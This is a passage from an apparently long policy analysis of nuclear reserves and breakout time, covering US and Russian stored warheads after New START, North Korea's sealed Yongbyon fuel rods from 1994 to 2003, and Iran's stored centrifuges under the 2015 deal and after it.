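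Russia says it is within the limits. In January 2025 the State Department judged with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above them in 2024, although it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number at times. Kristensen and Korda raised their estimate of deployed Russian warheads this year, but they attribute the change mainly to a reassessment of Russia's deployments. Payne and Schneider are more suspicious. They point out that Russia has had time to add warheads to its missiles since the last inspection in March 2020, but offer no direct evidence that it has done so.

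Air Force Global Strike Command told TWZ that it could put several warheads on its Minuteman missiles if the president ordered it, but would not discuss what the force was carrying. Gatilov, who had reason to accuse the Americans of a build-up, said in July that the United States was not yet officially discussing an increase in warheads. In *The 700 Club* (2026), published on 21 November, Lewis still wrote that Chinese growth might eventually lead the United States to upload warheads.

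Missile submarines are the weak point in monitoring, because one could return to port, take on more warheads and sail again without any outsider noticing. Lewis and Stein raised this possibility two days after the treaty expired, and Lewis said he would not be surprised if it happened. Without data exchanges, neither government can reliably rule it out.

Adding warheads to land-based missiles on a large scale would be slower and more visible. Kristensen and colleagues think that Russia could arm its bombers within days and its submarines within months, but would need several years to change the loading of all its land-based missiles. They repeat an earlier estimate that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 per cent. The 810 strategic warheads that they now estimate are in storage would add only about 45 per cent, so Russia would need warheads from elsewhere to reach 60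 per cent.

The rush to reload that some people feared did not come in the first ten months. The fear may have been exaggerated, but the Russian reserve may also have helped keep the American one in storage. Lavrov made Russian restraint depend on American restraint, and he could do so with some confidence because Russia had warheads to load in reply. Cost, other priorities and Trump's stated wish for a new treaty would also explain the American delay.

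### The case for loading the reserve

Keith Payne and Mark Schneider of the National Institute for Public Policy argued in June 2025 that the United States should leave New START and load reserve warheads onto its existing missiles and bombers. They think a force sized for Russia can't also cover China, which has built hundreds of missile silos and thousands of underground facilities. New weapons will take until the 2030s, and loading the reserves would be much quicker. They estimate that the Trident force could go from about 960 warheads to 1,626 within months, and the Minuteman force from 400 to 1,000 in three or four years. With bombers, the total would reach roughly 3,400, about twice the present number.

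Loading reserve warheads would also be cheap. Payne and Schneider cite a 2020 Congressional Budget Office estimate that loading enough to reach the START II limit of 3,500 would cost the Pentagon about $100 million. That low cost is one of the better arguments for having kept the reserve, since the new submarines and missiles will cost hundreds of billions.

Opponents doubt that the extra warheads would achieve much. Tyler Bowen of the US Naval War College calculates that China's roughly 350 new silos alone would take up about 700 of the roughly 1,600 warheads he counts as deployed, because planners would want two for each silo in case one failed. Uploading reserve warheads would cover the silos, but it would not help find China's mobile missiles, which hide under covers and travel among decoys. Any that survived could still destroy American cities.

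In *Rebuttals to Common Arguments for Deploying More U.S. Strategic Warheads* (2025), the Arms Control Association says it thinks Russia would respond, out of pride in its status, if the United States put extra warheads on its existing missiles. Supporters of this upload say Russia would have no need to respond, because the extra warheads would not give it any more targets to hit. Russia's missile production lines are already running, and it could keep them open for a few more years. The association cites estimates that the United States could add just under 2,000 warheads and Russia about 1,100, and this gap is one more reason for Russia to build missiles. Unequal reserves would then lead to an arms race in launchers, which take far longer to remove than warheads do.

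Bowen uses the same targeting logic to argue against the supporters of upload. If Russia would not need to respond to the United States adding warheads to existing missiles, the United States would not need to respond to Russia doing the same. It could then tolerate some Russian cheating on warhead numbers and worry only about new launchers, which satellites can see. It would also have less need for a reserve to match a Russian upload, though Bowen does not draw that conclusion.

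Kingston Reif, a former Pentagon official, makes a different objection in *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence* (2026). Warheads loaded to deal with China are no longer available as insurance against anything else. The Minuteman missiles are old and their replacement is years late. If a fault grounded all 400 of them today, the navy could make up for the loss by using the 660 or so spare places on its Trident missiles, but not if those places were already full. Reif accepts that more warheads might become necessary if China grows beyond current projections, but he sees no immediate need. He also doubts that uploading warheads would help in negotiations, because decades of American superiority did not persuade China to negotiate.

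Bowen would hold off on uploading warheads and spend money on pits, missiles and submarine parts instead. If China and Russia showed restraint, the United States would have lost little, and if they did not, it would be readier to compete. In discussing responsive infrastructure, Boyd asked whether factories could replace the stored warheads. Bowen would keep the warheads and add the factories, so his plan avoids Boyd's worry about depending on production that does not exist. But a Chinese planner who sees America expanding its warhead plants may not regard that as restraint, a problem Bowen does not discuss.

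### The proposal for 700 launchers each

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and issued a two-sentence declaration on nuclear weapons. They reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not mention limits or stored warheads.

Lewis proposed an agenda for that dialogue two days later. Each president would pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, the old New START limit, as long as the other two did the same. All three countries are already below it. They can count each other's missiles and bombers by satellite, so the pledge would not need inspections, which China has never accepted for its nuclear forces.

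| | Deployed launchers | Room below 700 | Warheads in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 659 (2022) | 41 | about 1,930 |
| Russia | 540 (2022) | 160 | about 810 strategic, and most of its 1,794 short-range ones |
| China | about 492 (2025) | about 208 | nearly all of about 620 |

China's empty silos fit the rules badly. Lewis calculates that China would have about 642 loaded launchers if it filled them all, which is still within the limit. China's stored warheads are also not a hedge in the American sense, because it normally keeps warheads apart from missiles even for forces in regular service. A limit on deployed warheads would therefore barely constrain China, while a limit on launchers would at least apply to something it has.

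An idea like Lewis's has failed before. In late 2009, when START I was about to expire, the White House suggested a short political pledge not to exceed the treaty's limits. Moscow refused, partly because only a ratified treaty could have let in foreign inspectors, whom Lewis's version does not need.

The pledge would not limit warheads, so the United States could load its whole reserve and still comply. But Payne and Schneider observe that the main limit on upload is the number of missiles and bombers available to carry warheads. A ceiling of 700 launchers would therefore cap an upload race, at perhaps twice today's American force, without requiring anyone to give up a stored warhead. Russia would probably ask about the closed submarine tubes and converted bombers. If the US Navy reopened all 56 tubes and filled them with missiles, the United States would have more than 700 launchers, and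 Russia could count the tubes when the submarines were in port.

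## North Korea's sealed fuel rods, 1994 to 2003

North Korea used its reserve, whereas the United States and Russia have, as far as outsiders can tell, left their reserve warheads in storage. From 1994 North Korea kept about 8,000 used fuel rods in a pond at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants worldwide, monitored them with seals, cameras and resident inspectors. In December 2002 North Korea cut the seals, and by its own account it had extracted all the plutonium in the rods by the end of June 2003.

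### What the rods contained

The rods came from a small reactor that started up in 1986. It supplied a nearby town with heat and electricity and made about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. North Korea kept inspectors out of its new plants until 1992. The inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In spring 1994 North Korea unloaded the whole reactor and shuffled the rods, so that inspectors could no longer use them to work out how much plutonium it had made earlier.

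In *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a briefing for Congress, Larry Niksch (2005) estimated that the rods held 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four to six bombs. To extract it, workers would have to truck the rods to a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, chop them up, dissolve them in nitric acid and use solvents to separate the plutonium. They would then have to turn it into metal, shape it and surround it with explosives precise enough to compress it evenly. North Korea already had the plant. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote in *Lessons learned from the North Korean nuclear crises* (2010) that the country had also already tested the non-nuclear parts of a bomb, so getting the plutonium was the critical step.

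In June 1994 the Clinton administration was seeking United Nations sanctions, and the Pentagon had a plan to bomb Yongbyon if North Korea began reprocessing. "We were willing to risk war," William Perry, then defence secretary, later said in the Frontline television documentary *Kim's Nuclear Gamble*. Former President Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, where North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, offered to freeze the nuclear programme.

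### A bargain in stages

The two governments signed a deal in Geneva that autumn, and the IAEA circulated the text as *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994). North Korea would shut down its reactor and reprocessing plant and stop building two much larger reactors. A consortium led by the United States would supply two light-water reactors, whose plutonium is much less useful for weapons, by a target date of 2003. The consortium would also send 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year until the first of these was running.

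In August 1994 Washington proposed sending the rods to a third country for reprocessing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accord Near on N. Korean Fuel Rods, U.S. Says*. Niksch reports that American negotiators gave up on immediate removal after the final round of talks began in September. Instead, North Korea would store the rods while the consortium built the reactors, and the two sides would later dispose of them without reprocessing in North Korea.

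According to the US government fact sheet *U.S.-Democratic People's Republic of Korea Agreed Framework* (1994), published by the Federation of American Scientists, North Korea would not receive any nuclear components for the first reactor until it had satisfied the IAEA about its past plutonium production. It would start shipping out the rods when those components began to arrive, and finish by the time the reactor was complete. If the consortium stopped building, North Korea would still have the rods. It probably wanted to keep them as leverage because its negotiators distrusted the United States. Its chief negotiator, Kang Sok-ju, told his American counterpart, Robert Gallucci, "You wish to strangle us."

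The Americans accepted the delay because they had more urgent worries. The two larger reactors could have made enough plutonium for nearly 30 bombs a year. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Ambassador Robert Gallucci* (1994), Gallucci said that the small reactor, construction of the larger ones and any movement of the rods into the reprocessing plant had to stop at once. Inspectors at the pond could check that the rods had not moved.

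This episode is some of the better evidence for the reassurance argument. The United States dropped its demand for immediate removal of the rods, and within a month it had an agreement that shut down a much larger programme. The concession may not have been necessary, though, because North Korea might have given up the rods in exchange for more oil or faster diplomatic recognition.

### Steel cans for corroding fuel

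Robert Alvarez (2003), who went to Yongbyon in November 1994 with the first official American delegation, could barely see the rods through algae and particles from their corroding metal casings. Water reaching the uranium inside could produce explosive hydrogen, and the wet uranium could catch fire when workers lifted it out.

American contractors and North Korean workers brushed and rinsed the rods under water, then sealed them in steel canisters filled with inert gas. Hecker described the 400 canisters to the Senate in *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea* (2004). Congress grudgingly paid about $20 million for the work. Alvarez says it was finished by October 1997, but Hecker says June 2000.

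By 2002 much of the fuel rods' radioactivity had decayed, which made them safer to truck to the reprocessing plant, while the idle factories and building sites had deteriorated. North Korean officials told Hecker that the smaller of the two unfinished reactors had been within a year of completion in 1994. When he drove past it ten years later, he saw cracked concrete and badly corroded steel. The freeze therefore did lasting damage to North Korea's ability to make plutonium in large amounts, but the plutonium it had already made remained available.

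### What each side delivered

Gallucci argued in a Frontline interview, *Robert Gallucci* (2003), that both governments had kept the "hard" parts of the bargain. North Korea froze its plants, admitted inspectors and let the Americans seal the fuel rods in cans. The consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), sent the oil, though sometimes late.

The reactors fell far behind schedule. KEDO broke ground in August 1997 but did not pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002, according to NTI's *Geumho-Jigu Light Water Reactor Site*. Niksch blames some of the delay on North Korean obstruction and military provocations, but says American officials admitted off the record that the Clinton administration was in no hurry. North Korea did not have to start shipping out the rods until nuclear components arrived, and none had, so the delay also kept the rods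 in the country.

Progress on the political promises was also poor. The United States eased its economic sanctions slightly in 1995 and lifted most of them in 2000. The two countries never opened the planned offices in each other's capitals, mainly because North Korea held back. Hecker cites two specialists, Robert Carlin and John Lewis, who thought North Korea saw normal relations as the central part of the deal, while the United States saw the deal mainly as a way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

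From 1996 or earlier, North Korea also cheated by seeking centrifuge technology from Pakistan to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment, but it committed North Korea to carrying out a 1991 agreement with South Korea that banned it. The Clinton administration reportedly learned of the effort in 1998 or 1999. The seals on the fuel-rod pond could not detect this effort, because it took place elsewhere and used none of the sealed material.

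### From broken seals to plutonium

In early October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew about the enrichment programme. The Americans said that the North Koreans admitted to it, but North Korea later denied having done so. In November KEDO suspended the oil shipments. North Korea responded by restarting its plutonium programme, with an intensity that Bush administration officials admitted surprised them. The table draws on the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) and on what North Korean officials told Hecker.

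| Date | Event | Days since North Korea cut the seals at the pond |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2002 | North Korea tells the IAEA that it is ending the freeze | 10 days before |
| 22 December | It cuts the seals at the pond and disables the cameras | 0 |
| 23–24 December | It removes the seals at the reprocessing plant | 1–2 |
| 31 December | The last inspectors leave | 9 |
| 10 January 2003 | It announces its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 19 |
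| Mid-January | It starts reprocessing the rods | about 24 |
| End of June | It finishes | about 190 |

North Korea separated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium in a little over six months after breaking the seals. If the plant worked at a steady pace, it would have separated the first 6 kilograms in five or six weeks, by late February. Turning the plutonium into metal needed extra equipment, which took three months to install, so a first bomb would have taken longer.

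The reserve of sealed rods saved North Korea about a year on its first bomb and four or five years on a small arsenal. Without the rods, it would have had to restart the reactor and run it that long to make as much plutonium.

These dates come from North Korea, and American intelligence could not verify them. When Hecker visited in January 2004, he found no fuel in the pond. His hosts let him pick a closed canister at random and open it under water, and it held no rods. They also showed him a jar of what they said was plutonium metal. He could not confirm that the plant had run in early 2003, but he later wrote that the metal had come from the stored rods and that North Korea used it as fuel for its first nuclear test. That test, in October 2006, yielded slightly less than a kiloton, compared with about 21 kilotons for the Nagasaki bomb.

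### Warning without a response

The monitoring worked as intended. North Korea announced what it was going to do, and inspectors reported each broken seal within days. According to the IAEA, its director general, ElBaradei, dismissed the claim that North Korea needed the plants for electricity, calling the reprocessing plant "irrelevant" to producing it. In the earlier worked example, a shorter lag let the other side start loading its own reserve sooner. In 2003 the United States had warning but no agreed response to carry out.

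The administration refused one-to-one talks with North Korea and was divided over whether to negotiate at all. China, Russia and South Korea opposed sanctions and the use of force. By late January, news outlets were reporting that American satellites had seen trucks moving rods at Yongbyon, and Jon Wolfsthal (2003), in *Getting Back to Go*, discussed whether North Korea was crossing a "red line". On 3 March Ashton Carter, a former Pentagon official, told Frontline (*Ashton Carter*, 2003) that it might already be too late to talk North Korea out of the bomb. By North Korea's account, the plant had by then been running for almost seven weeks and had separated about one bomb's worth of plutonium.

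In early May a senior official told the New York Times, "We think they are bluffing." By then the plant would have processed about two-thirds of the rods. Talks among six governments began in August, after the work was finished. KEDO slowed construction of the reactors in February. According to its *LWR Turnkey Contract*, it suspended the project from 1 December, more than eleven months after North Korea cut the seals at the pond.

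The contrast between 1994 and 2003 supports Fred Ikle's point that detection alone may not deter a violator. In 1994 North Korea agreed to a freeze when it faced likely sanctions and a possible air strike and could gain talks by stopping. In 2003 the United States offered no comparable deal and carried out no threat. North Korean officials did worry about a strike, and in January 2004 a vice foreign minister, Kim Gye Gwan, asked Hecker's group whether the United States might attack because North Korea had finished reprocessing.

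A ready response would also have been dangerous. North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul, and in 1994 officials feared that even sanctions might start a war. In early 2003, the United States was preparing to invade Iraq. Any response would have needed to be quick, because once the inspectors left, the United States could see trucks from above but could not tell how much plutonium North Korea had separated.

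### Whether the freeze was worth the risk

Critics in Congress said in 1994 that the United States had given in to blackmail and that North Korea would cheat. Senator John McCain told Gallucci that he would use force, if necessary, rather than accept such a deal. The Hoover Institution objected that North Korea did not have to dismantle its plants until both new reactors were complete, many years later.

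Gallucci concedes the critics were right about the cheating. He argues that negotiators should assume the other side will cheat and ask whether they would still be better off with the deal. He estimates that without it, North Korea would have had more than 100 nuclear weapons by 2003. Hecker agrees that North Korea could have built a hundred or more, but in 2010 he estimated that it had enough plutonium for only four to eight. The freeze kept the larger reactors from ever running, so even after the breakout North Korea could make only about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year.

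Hecker, who is more critical of how the deal ended, thinks that by confronting North Korea over enrichment, the Bush administration replaced a threat that was years from producing bombs with one that was months away. The CIA did not expect enrichment to yield bombs before about 2005. The stored rods had made it risky for the United States to punish cheating elsewhere in the programme, because ending the deal left North Korea free to use them. Hecker also stresses that North Korea gained political influence from a few crude weapons, so the small size of its reserve was only somewhat reassuring. In One Decision's *Me vs North Korea's Nukes Part One*, a much later interview, Gallucci estimated that North Korea probably had 50 to 100 weapons.

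Sending the rods abroad at the start would have removed the quickest route to a bomb, and Iran accepted a similar condition for most of its enriched uranium in 2015. But North Korea would have had little left to bargain with if the reactors never came. A compromise would have been to ship the rods in instalments as construction advanced, instead of waiting for the reactors' nuclear components. Corrosion would have made shipments difficult until the canning was finished, but KEDO started digging the reactors' foundations in 2001, so some rods could have left the country before the deal collapsed.

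## Iran's stored centrifuges, 2015 to 2026

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Unlike North Korea, which had kept its fuel rods, Iran sent most of its enriched uranium abroad, but it kept its surplus centrifuges in a monitored hall at Natanz, its main enrichment site. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and 16 months later Iran was putting some of the stored machines back into service.

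### A limit measured in months

A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, from the slightly heavier uranium-238. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Power reactors use fuel of up to about 5 per cent, and bombs need about 90 per cent. One machine enriches the gas only a little, so a plant pipes 160 to 180 of them together in a cascade.

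The Obama administration estimated that before the deal Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in two or three months. It wanted to lengthen that to about a year, so other governments would have time to notice a breakout and respond. The estimate didn't include the time needed to build the weapon itself. A 2026 proposal would also use breakout time to set limits on AI.

Breakout time depends on how fast the centrifuges can enrich uranium, how much enriched uranium is in stock, and how enriched it already is. The deal, which the UN Security Council (2015) endorsed, capped all three. According to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, Iran cut its basic IR-1 centrifuges from nearly 20,000 to about 6,100 and could use only 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. For 15 years it could keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas and enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent, down from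 almost 20 per cent before the deal.

Figures from Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, show why the caps on uranium mattered as much as the cap on machines. Iran Watch measures enrichment in separative work units and puts an IR-1's output at about 0.8 units a year. The last column applies that rate to the 5,060 machines.

| Starting material | Uranium needed for one bomb | Separative work units needed | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
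|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 4,485 kg | 3,893 | 11.5 months |
| Enriched to about 5 per cent | 427 kg | 1,197 | 3.5 months |
| Enriched to about 60 per cent | 33 kg | 112 | 10 days |

About 70 per cent of the enrichment work needed for a bomb is done by the time uranium reaches 5 per cent, and 97 per cent by the time it reaches 60 per cent. The 300 kg of gas Iran was permitted contained 202.8 kg of uranium, less than half of what a bomb would need, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium. Using the permitted stock would have shortened the 11.5 months somewhat, but rearranging the cascades would have added time.

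The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that criticised parts of the deal, put the breakout time at 7 to 13 months. The low figure assumed that Iran would reinstall its stored IR-2m centrifuges, a newer type, of which it had roughly 1,000 at the main Natanz plant before the deal. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2021) later estimated that six cascades of IR-2ms, about the same number of machines, could produce 3,830 units a year, compared with 4,554 for all 5,060 IR-1s. The stored IR-2ms could therefore have nearly doubled Iran's output.

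A year of breakout time is useful only if someone notices when the breakout starts. Iran let the IAEA use electronic seals that transmitted their status, and gave inspectors daily access to Natanz on request. If inspectors suspected secret work elsewhere and Iran objected to a visit, the deal's procedure for settling the dispute took at most 24 days, a small part of a year but a large part of the earlier breakout time of two or three months.

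### What Iran stored, sold and disabled

Sanctions relief depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran had taken the required steps, so Iran worked fast. World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants*, citing the Institute, reported that workers removed 4,112 IR-1s from one hall in about four weeks, or 147 a day. They removed only six IR-2ms a day.

The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (16 January 2016) confirmed that the surplus centrifuges were in Hall B at Natanz under continuous monitoring. Iran had also stored the pipework, valves and electrical equipment that connected them. It could replace broken IR-1s with stored ones, one for one, after inspectors confirmed the breakage. The stored IR-2ms had almost no such use, because all 5,060 working centrifuges were IR-1s. The IR-2ms were a reserve in the full sense, although the deal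 did not call them one.

Iran stored centrifuges but eliminated 98 per cent of its uranium stock, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) reports that Iran shipped out 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes). In return for the uranium it sold, Iran received natural uranium, which takes far more work to turn into a bomb.

Iran had been building a reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium for one or two bombs a year. Iran removed the core vessel and filled its openings with concrete, and the IAEA verified that the vessel was unusable. The vessel stayed in Iran. At the Natanz pilot plant, workers disabled one cascade by removing the rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes.

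| Item | What Iran did with it by January 2016 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| About 13,000 IR-1 centrifuges | Stored as spares | Most were still in storage in 2021 |
| More than 1,000 IR-2m and 164 IR-4 centrifuges | Stored | Iran started reinstalling them in September 2019 |
| Most enriched uranium | Sold abroad or diluted | Iran had to enrich more; it passed the cap in July 2019 |
| Arak core | Filled with concrete | Iran had not revived the original design by February 2021 |
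| One pilot-plant cascade | Disabled with epoxy resin | Iran was replacing it with newer machines in February 2021 |

### Why Iran accepted the terms

Iran wanted an end to the sanctions on its oil and banks, and the individual terms also suited it. Russia supplied the fuel for its only nuclear power station, so it had little immediate civilian use for its enriched uranium. It would also get a modern research reactor at Arak, designed with foreign help and under Iranian management.

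In January 2014 President Hassan Rouhani told CNN that Iran would not destroy existing centrifuges under any circumstances. Storing them met that condition. Rouhani was negotiating in public and had reason to overstate what he couldn't accept, but Iran did give up the Arak core and most of its uranium while keeping the centrifuges intact.

Iranian officials also stressed that they could undo the concessions. Iran stated in the deal's text that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its commitments, in whole or in part. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on state television in August 2017 that Iran could return to 20 per cent enrichment within five days. In January 2019 he said that Iran had quietly bought a second set of tubes for the Arak reactor. He was speaking partly to Iranian critics of the deal and partly to Washington, so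 his claims are weak evidence of what Iran could do. The reactor stayed as it was for at least the next two years, but Iran did put the stored centrifuges back into operation.

### A year of waiting, then small steps

President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year while European governments tried to preserve its trade. According to an IAEA report, Iran announced on 8 May 2019 that it would stop some of its measures, citing its rights under the deal.

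| Date | Iran's step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Its stock reaches 205.0 kg of enriched uranium, just over the 202.8 kg limit |
| 8 July 2019 | It enriches uranium to 4.5 per cent |
| September 2019 | It starts reinstalling stored IR-2m and IR-4 centrifuges at the Natanz pilot plant |
| November 2020 | It starts enriching with IR-2ms at the main Natanz plant |
| 4 January 2021 | It resumes enrichment to almost 20 per cent at Fordow, an underground plant |
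| 23 February 2021 | It ends the extra monitoring it had accepted in the deal |
| April 2021 | It starts enriching to 60 per cent |

Monitoring of the stored centrifuges worked. On 25 September 2019 the IAEA (2019) verified that Iran was refitting pipes at the pilot plant and had begun to install 164 machines of each type. Iran broke the limits openly and a little at a time, so no single step seemed large enough to justify a drastic response. It hoped the pressure would bring back the sanctions relief.

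Some of the preparation may have been secret. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges* (2021) notes that Iran rapidly installed many new models in 2019, including seven types outside its agreed plan. The Institute infers that Iran had continued to develop centrifuges under the deal and had secretly sped up the work by the time the United States left, if not earlier.

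### How much the store contributed

The stored machines mattered most at the start. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2019), a Washington group opposed to the deal, Iran's enrichment capacity had risen from about 4,550 to 6,200 units a year by November 2019. At the output rates the Institute gives, the two cascades from storage would account for about 70 per cent of that increase.

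The IAEA (2021) reported that Iran then moved the IR-2m cascade from the pilot plant to the main one. Murphy (2021) reported in *Iran Adds Machines at Enrichment Plant Struck by Blast* that Iran had installed up to 1,044 IR-2ms and 348 IR-4s in the main plant by 21 April 2021. Iran had stored about the same number of IR-2ms, and the Institute called their return a "build-back". At least half of the IR-4s must have been new, since Iran had stored only 164.

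The first IR-2m cascade began enriching in early November 2020, and Iran installed the next five in a little over five months. That is slower than the two cascades a month Albright and colleagues assumed in their breakout estimate, although a government racing for a bomb would presumably have installed them faster.

The store also gave Iran a reserve against sabotage of its factories. The assembly centre at Natanz could make several thousand advanced centrifuges a year until an attack wrecked it in 2020. The Institute estimated that Iran's capacity then fell to several hundred a year. The stored IR-2ms and IR-4s equalled more than a year's production at that rate.

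Iran made little use of the other 13,000 machines. Albright and colleagues found that it took 221 IR-1s out of storage over three reporting periods in 2020 and early 2021, all to replace broken ones. In November 2021, it had 6,290 of its remaining 16,000 or so IR-1s installed. By then, about 2,100 advanced machines were producing almost 50 percent more than all the IR-1s combined.

Most of the later growth came from newly built machines. By May 2025 Iran had 14,637 IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6 centrifuges installed, according to Iran Watch. Even if every stored IR-2m and IR-4 had survived, they would have been at most about 9 per cent of this total. About 7,300 IR-1s were running then, not many more than the deal had allowed.

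Most of the reserve consisted of IR-1s, which hardly mattered because better machines had made them obsolete. The smaller remainder mattered because it let Iran start expanding before its factories had recovered. The two most provocative steps did not depend on the reserve. Iran enriched to 20 per cent with 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow, the same number the deal had let it leave installed there for other work, and to 60 per cent with IR-4s and IR-6s.

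### From a year to less than a week

The IAEA counts Iran's centrifuges and uranium, and others use its counts to estimate breakout times. In February 2021 inspectors found 2,967.8 kg of enriched uranium, more than 14 times the 2015 nuclear deal's limit. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in about three months, roughly the same breakout time as before the deal.

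By May 2025 Iran had 9,247.6 kg of enriched uranium, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's nuclear breakout capability survives Israeli assault*. That included 408.6 kg at 60 per cent, enough for nine bombs by the usual measure or 12 by Iran Watch's. The advanced centrifuges then running could do about 49,000 separative work units a year, about 12 times the capacity of the 5,060 IR-1s. In theory, the advanced centrifuges could have finished the enrichment for one bomb in less than a day. American military intelligence allowed for practical delays and estimated that month that Iran would probably need less than a week.

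The government that wanted a year's warning in 2015 therefore had only a few days' warning in 2025. The Institute wrote in 2021 that the knowledge Iran had gained was irreversible, and that a revived deal would give only five or six months' warning if Iran again stored its advanced centrifuges. To restore the full year, Iran would have to destroy them.

### The strikes and the missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to see it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined the 12-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged the three plants known to be working.

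Officials disagreed about how much the Israeli and U.S. strikes had set Iran back. Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* lists unnamed officials who thought the centrifuges were largely intact, an American intelligence chief who said rebuilding would take years, and a Pentagon estimate of one to two years. According to CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, IAEA head Rafael Grossi thought most if not all of the centrifuges had suffered "significant physical damage". Iran Watch counted almost 4,000 advanced machines that were installed but not running. These were less vulnerable to a sudden loss of power, and Iran might salvage some of them.

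Iran may also have centrifuges that inspectors have not counted, because they have been unable to monitor production since February 2021. If Iran built 10 per cent more than it installed at its declared sites, it would have about 1,300 spare advanced machines, by Iran Watch's estimate. A plant with 1,566 machines would fit in one ice-hockey rink. It could turn uranium enriched to 60 per cent into fuel for five bombs in about a month, but would need two years and nine months if it started from natural uranium.

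Iran's most valuable reserve is now its enriched uranium, and nobody outside Iran knows for certain where it is. After the June 2025 strikes, Iran barred inspectors from the bombed sites. That September, Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions that the 2015 nuclear deal had ended. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in March 2026 that the agency believed a significant amount of the most enriched uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan.

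The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the fighting lasted until a ceasefire on 8 April. Nuclear sites were hit in this war too, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Israel Hayom (2026) reports that in May American intelligence estimated Iran was nine months to a year from a weapon, the same as after the 2025 strikes and longer than the three to six months estimated before them. These figures probably include the time needed to build the weapon, because the uranium was only days from weapon grade, so they do not show that bombing had restored the deal's one-year margin. Any estimate is also less reliable when inspectors cannot see the machines or the uranium.

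Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June that required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The two governments failed to agree on the details by the 17 August deadline. On 12 November, Trump said the United States did not need a deal.

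The next day the IAEA reported that it did not know where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). It had also seen regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels, which may mean that Iran is moving uranium to the plant, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The only site inspected in the previous quarter was the undamaged power station at Bushehr, Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). In early December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran was still willing to talk if the Americans were sincere, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

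### Did reversibility make the deal fragile or possible?

Critics think the deal was too easy to undo. The Jerusalem Post, describing the Israeli view in 2026, calls 2015 to 2018 a pause in which Iran froze large parts of its programme without dismantling them. The Institute's estimates support part of this criticism, since the stored IR-2ms might have cut breakout time from about a year to seven months.

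But the United States, not Iran, was the first to leave the deal. Trump's main complaints were that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its allies in the region. Those complaints would have remained even if Iran had destroyed every spare centrifuge. The stored machines let Iran respond faster after the United States left, but they saved it perhaps only a year or two. Without them, Iran would still have had 5,060 working IR-1s, the machines at Fordow and its factories.

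The United States could also reverse its side of the deal, and it did so faster than Iran. It had suspended its sanctions without repealing the laws behind them, so the president could restore them by signing an order. Iran needed weeks to reinstall its first cascades and years to rebuild its uranium stock. A deal that required Iran to destroy everything it had stored, in return for sanctions relief that the president could cancel in a day, would have been even more lopsided, and Iran would probably have refused it.

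Rouhani's refusal to destroy centrifuges is fairly good evidence that storage helped to produce an agreement. It is not conclusive, because negotiators never publicly offered Iran better terms for destroying them. They might, for example, have pressed Iran to destroy only the 1,000 or so IR-2ms, which were of no use as spares, and let it keep the IR-1s. That would have removed most of the risk posed by the stored machines while leaving Iran with more than 90 per cent of them.

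The reserve worked poorly as insurance for Iran. Iran's nuclear expansion did not bring back the sanctions relief. Israel, which had never accepted the deal, saw the growing stock of 60 per cent uranium as preparation for a bomb and eventually attacked. Iran's slow, open response to a broken agreement looked to its rivals much like a breakout, as the mistrust argument predicts.

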